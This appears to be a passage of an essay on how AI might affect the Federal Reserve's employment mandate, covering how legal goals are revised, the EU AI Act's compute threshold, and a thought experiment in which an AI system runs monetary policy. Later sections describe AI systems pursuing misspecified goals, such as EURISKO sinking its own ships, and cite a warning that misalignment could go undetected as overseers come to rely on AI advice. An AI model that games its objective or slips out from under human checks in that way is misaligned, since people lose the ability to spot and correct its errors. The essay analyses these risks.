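Nobody has yet established that AI has changed total employment. Barr judged in February that it had not yet had a substantial effect, though it might already be hurting some young workers. One study of payroll records found that employment of early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen compared with employment of experienced workers in the same jobs and young workers elsewhere. Another paper found that AI replaced people at particular tasks but had small effects on overall employment, because workers moved to other tasks and firms expanded elsewhere. In August, Warsh described the labour market as consistent with full employment and attributed slow job growth partly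 to a barely growing labour force.

The debate is therefore mostly about what the Fed should do if AI starts to cause widespread unemployment.

### Is the employment goal false?

The Federal Reserve's goal of maximum employment can't be false, because wanting people to have jobs isn't a belief about causes. The assumption that the Fed can raise employment by lowering interest rates is true when demand is weak and false when unemployment is structural. The meaning of "maximum" determines whether the goal depends on that assumption in the structural case.

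If the Fed's employment goal means a fixed unemployment rate, it can become impossible to keep meeting. If AI raised the natural rate of unemployment to 6%, the Fed could hold unemployment at the Humphrey-Hawkins Act's 4% target only for a while, and only with inflation that kept rising.

If "maximum" means the most employment possible with stable prices, the target changes with the economy, so AI doesn't make the goal mistaken. The Fed adopted roughly this reading in 2012, in its *Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy*. It declined to set a fixed goal for employment because the maximum depends largely on things other than monetary policy and can change.

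This is the better reading, but it makes failure harder to detect. If unemployment stays at 7% after a recession, officials can call 7% the new natural rate and stop trying to lower it. In Barr's jobless boom, the Fed could truthfully report maximum employment while millions of people who wanted work had none, and Congress would not have got what most people understand by "maximum employment".

### Three ways to correct a legal goal

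Congress could amend the law, and only Congress can give another agency the money and duty to retrain people whom lower interest rates can't help. But amending it is slow and depends on enough legislators caring. The law's sentence about money growth, for example, is still in force more than thirty years after Greenspan told Congress that the relationships behind it had largely broken down.

An agency can also reinterpret the goal, as the Fed did in 2012. This is quick, can draw on new evidence, and avoids reopening the whole law to political bargaining. But the agency then decides how to judge its own performance, so a Fed that had allowed too much unemployment would have a motive to call it structural.

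Legislators can instead specify in advance who may change part of a law and on what grounds, using a revision clause like the one in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to be one that could pose systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents.

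The threshold rests on the assumption that more computation in training produces more capable, and so riskier, models. Computation is easy to count, but better algorithms can weaken this link. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers could match a model at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of the original amount, and the presumption would not apply to their model.

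Article 51 therefore lets the European Commission change the threshold and add other indicators when technology makes this necessary. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses none. The Commission had not changed the figure by July 2025, when its guidelines for developers still used 10²⁵. Any later change would appear in the EU's Official Journal.

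A clause like this helps only if somebody uses it, and only with the parts of a law that its drafters expected to change. The Commission can change the threshold more easily than it can question whether to presume risk from computation at all. Still, the Act states the reason for the threshold and assigns somebody to check it, which section 2A has never done for money growth.

A useful clause for the Fed's employment goal could require the Fed to publish how much unemployment it considers structural, with its evidence, and require Congress or the labour department to respond. Outsiders could then challenge the estimate, and somebody would be responsible for the people whom rate cuts couldn't help. The clause would not need to change a number, because officials already revise their estimates of long-run unemployment.

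### Giving the mandate to an AI system

Suppose Congress gave the Fed's goals to an AI system and told it to minimise

(U − 4)² + (π − 2)²

where U is unemployment and π is inflation, both in per cent. The natural rate has risen to 6%, and the system knows this. It also knows that inflation rises by half a point a year for each point that unemployment is below 6%. If it plans one year at a time, it holds unemployment at 4.4% in the first year, and inflation rises to 2.8%. The next year it accepts 4.7% unemployment and 3.4% inflation. Each year it gains less, until both unemployment and inflation are at 6%. People are no more likely to have jobs than if the system had kept inflation at 2%.

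The system's model of the economy is correct throughout, so the problem is the fixed 4% target and the short planning horizon. If each year's results counted 95% as much as those of the year before, inflation would settle at only 2.2%. Planning further ahead would prevent most of the harm here, but the system would still pursue the 4% target whether or not it was the right one.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, doubt that anyone can state such objectives fully in advance. They study financial regulation rather than interest rates. AI should generally help with routine bank supervision, they argue, because it has plenty of data and rules that mostly stay fixed while a decision is being made. Preventing and handling financial crises is different because a typical rich country has a systemic crisis about one year in 43, each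 crisis differs in its details, and officials often discover what they want to protect only once a crisis has begun.

One example of a badly specified goal comes from the 1980s, when a program called EURISKO beat human players at a naval war game. It sank its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. A human admiral doesn't need to be told not to do this, but a designer who forgot to forbid it in a program would discover the mistake only when the program sank the ships.

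Danielsson and Uthemann explain that in a severe crisis, government ministers, regulators, judges and bankers meet and share what they know, including things nobody has written down. They may abandon their earlier goals or even suspend a law that stands in the way. An AI system would have to reproduce this process to do the job well. Danielsson and Uthemann wrote that the AI of 2024 merely matched patterns, and some of what they say about its abilities is now out of date. A current language model might well point out that 4% unemployment is no longer a sensible target. Their point about objectives still holds, because even a more capable system can't follow a goal that people have yet to agree on.

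They also suggest that in a crisis, people could set the objectives and let AI work out how to achieve them. They recommend that authorities require AI systems to explain their conclusions and estimate their likely accuracy, and run competing systems from several vendors.

Brunnermeier (2026) gives a stronger warning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the same Jackson Hole conference as Warsh's speech. He describes a scenario in which AI agents understand people better than people understand the agents. People could then neither fully specify an agent's objective in terms they understand nor verify it from outside, so they couldn't detect misalignment. He presents this as an extreme case to prepare for and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

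His example is a trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates. It was supposed to earn good returns for the risk it took, but it learned to hold long-term bonds, which had always done well, and it keeps holding them when rates rise. Similarly, a system trained on decades in which most rises in unemployment came from weak demand might learn to cut interest rates whenever unemployment rises. It would do well in tests on past recessions but fail the first time the unemployment was structural.

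"Undetectable" may be too strong, though. The researchers who audited the hospital risk score found its error without understanding how the software worked, because they had independent measures of patients' health. Anyone can likewise compare a central bank's decisions with what happens to jobs and prices. But the auditors had data on tens of thousands of patients, whereas a central bank sees a recession only every few years, and each decision takes a year or more to have its full effect. A central bank could do a lot of damage before the results clearly showed that its objective was flawed.

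A human committee can notice that its target no longer makes sense. In 2026, members of the Federal Reserve's committee questioned the natural rate, looked at graduates and other groups whose circumstances don't show in the average, disagreed in public about AI, and told elected officials that dealing with some unemployment might be their job. A system scored only on unemployment (U) and inflation (π) would gain from doing these things only if they improved its score.

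Discretion doesn't guarantee good judgement. If Sargent and his colleagues are right, officials in the 1970s shared a false belief about unemployment and acted on it for years. A committee is also open to pressure. Bostic gave his interview while the White House was demanding deep rate cuts and the President was trying to remove Cook. An AI system with fixed instructions would be harder to pressure, although somebody could still change the instructions.

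As an adviser, an AI system could forecast unemployment under several estimates of the natural rate, and the committee would decide which estimate to believe and what to aim for. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that as the advice proves right on simple questions, officials will rely on it for harder ones, until the system is in effect making the decisions. That change would be hard to notice in ordinary years, when the committee and the system agree.
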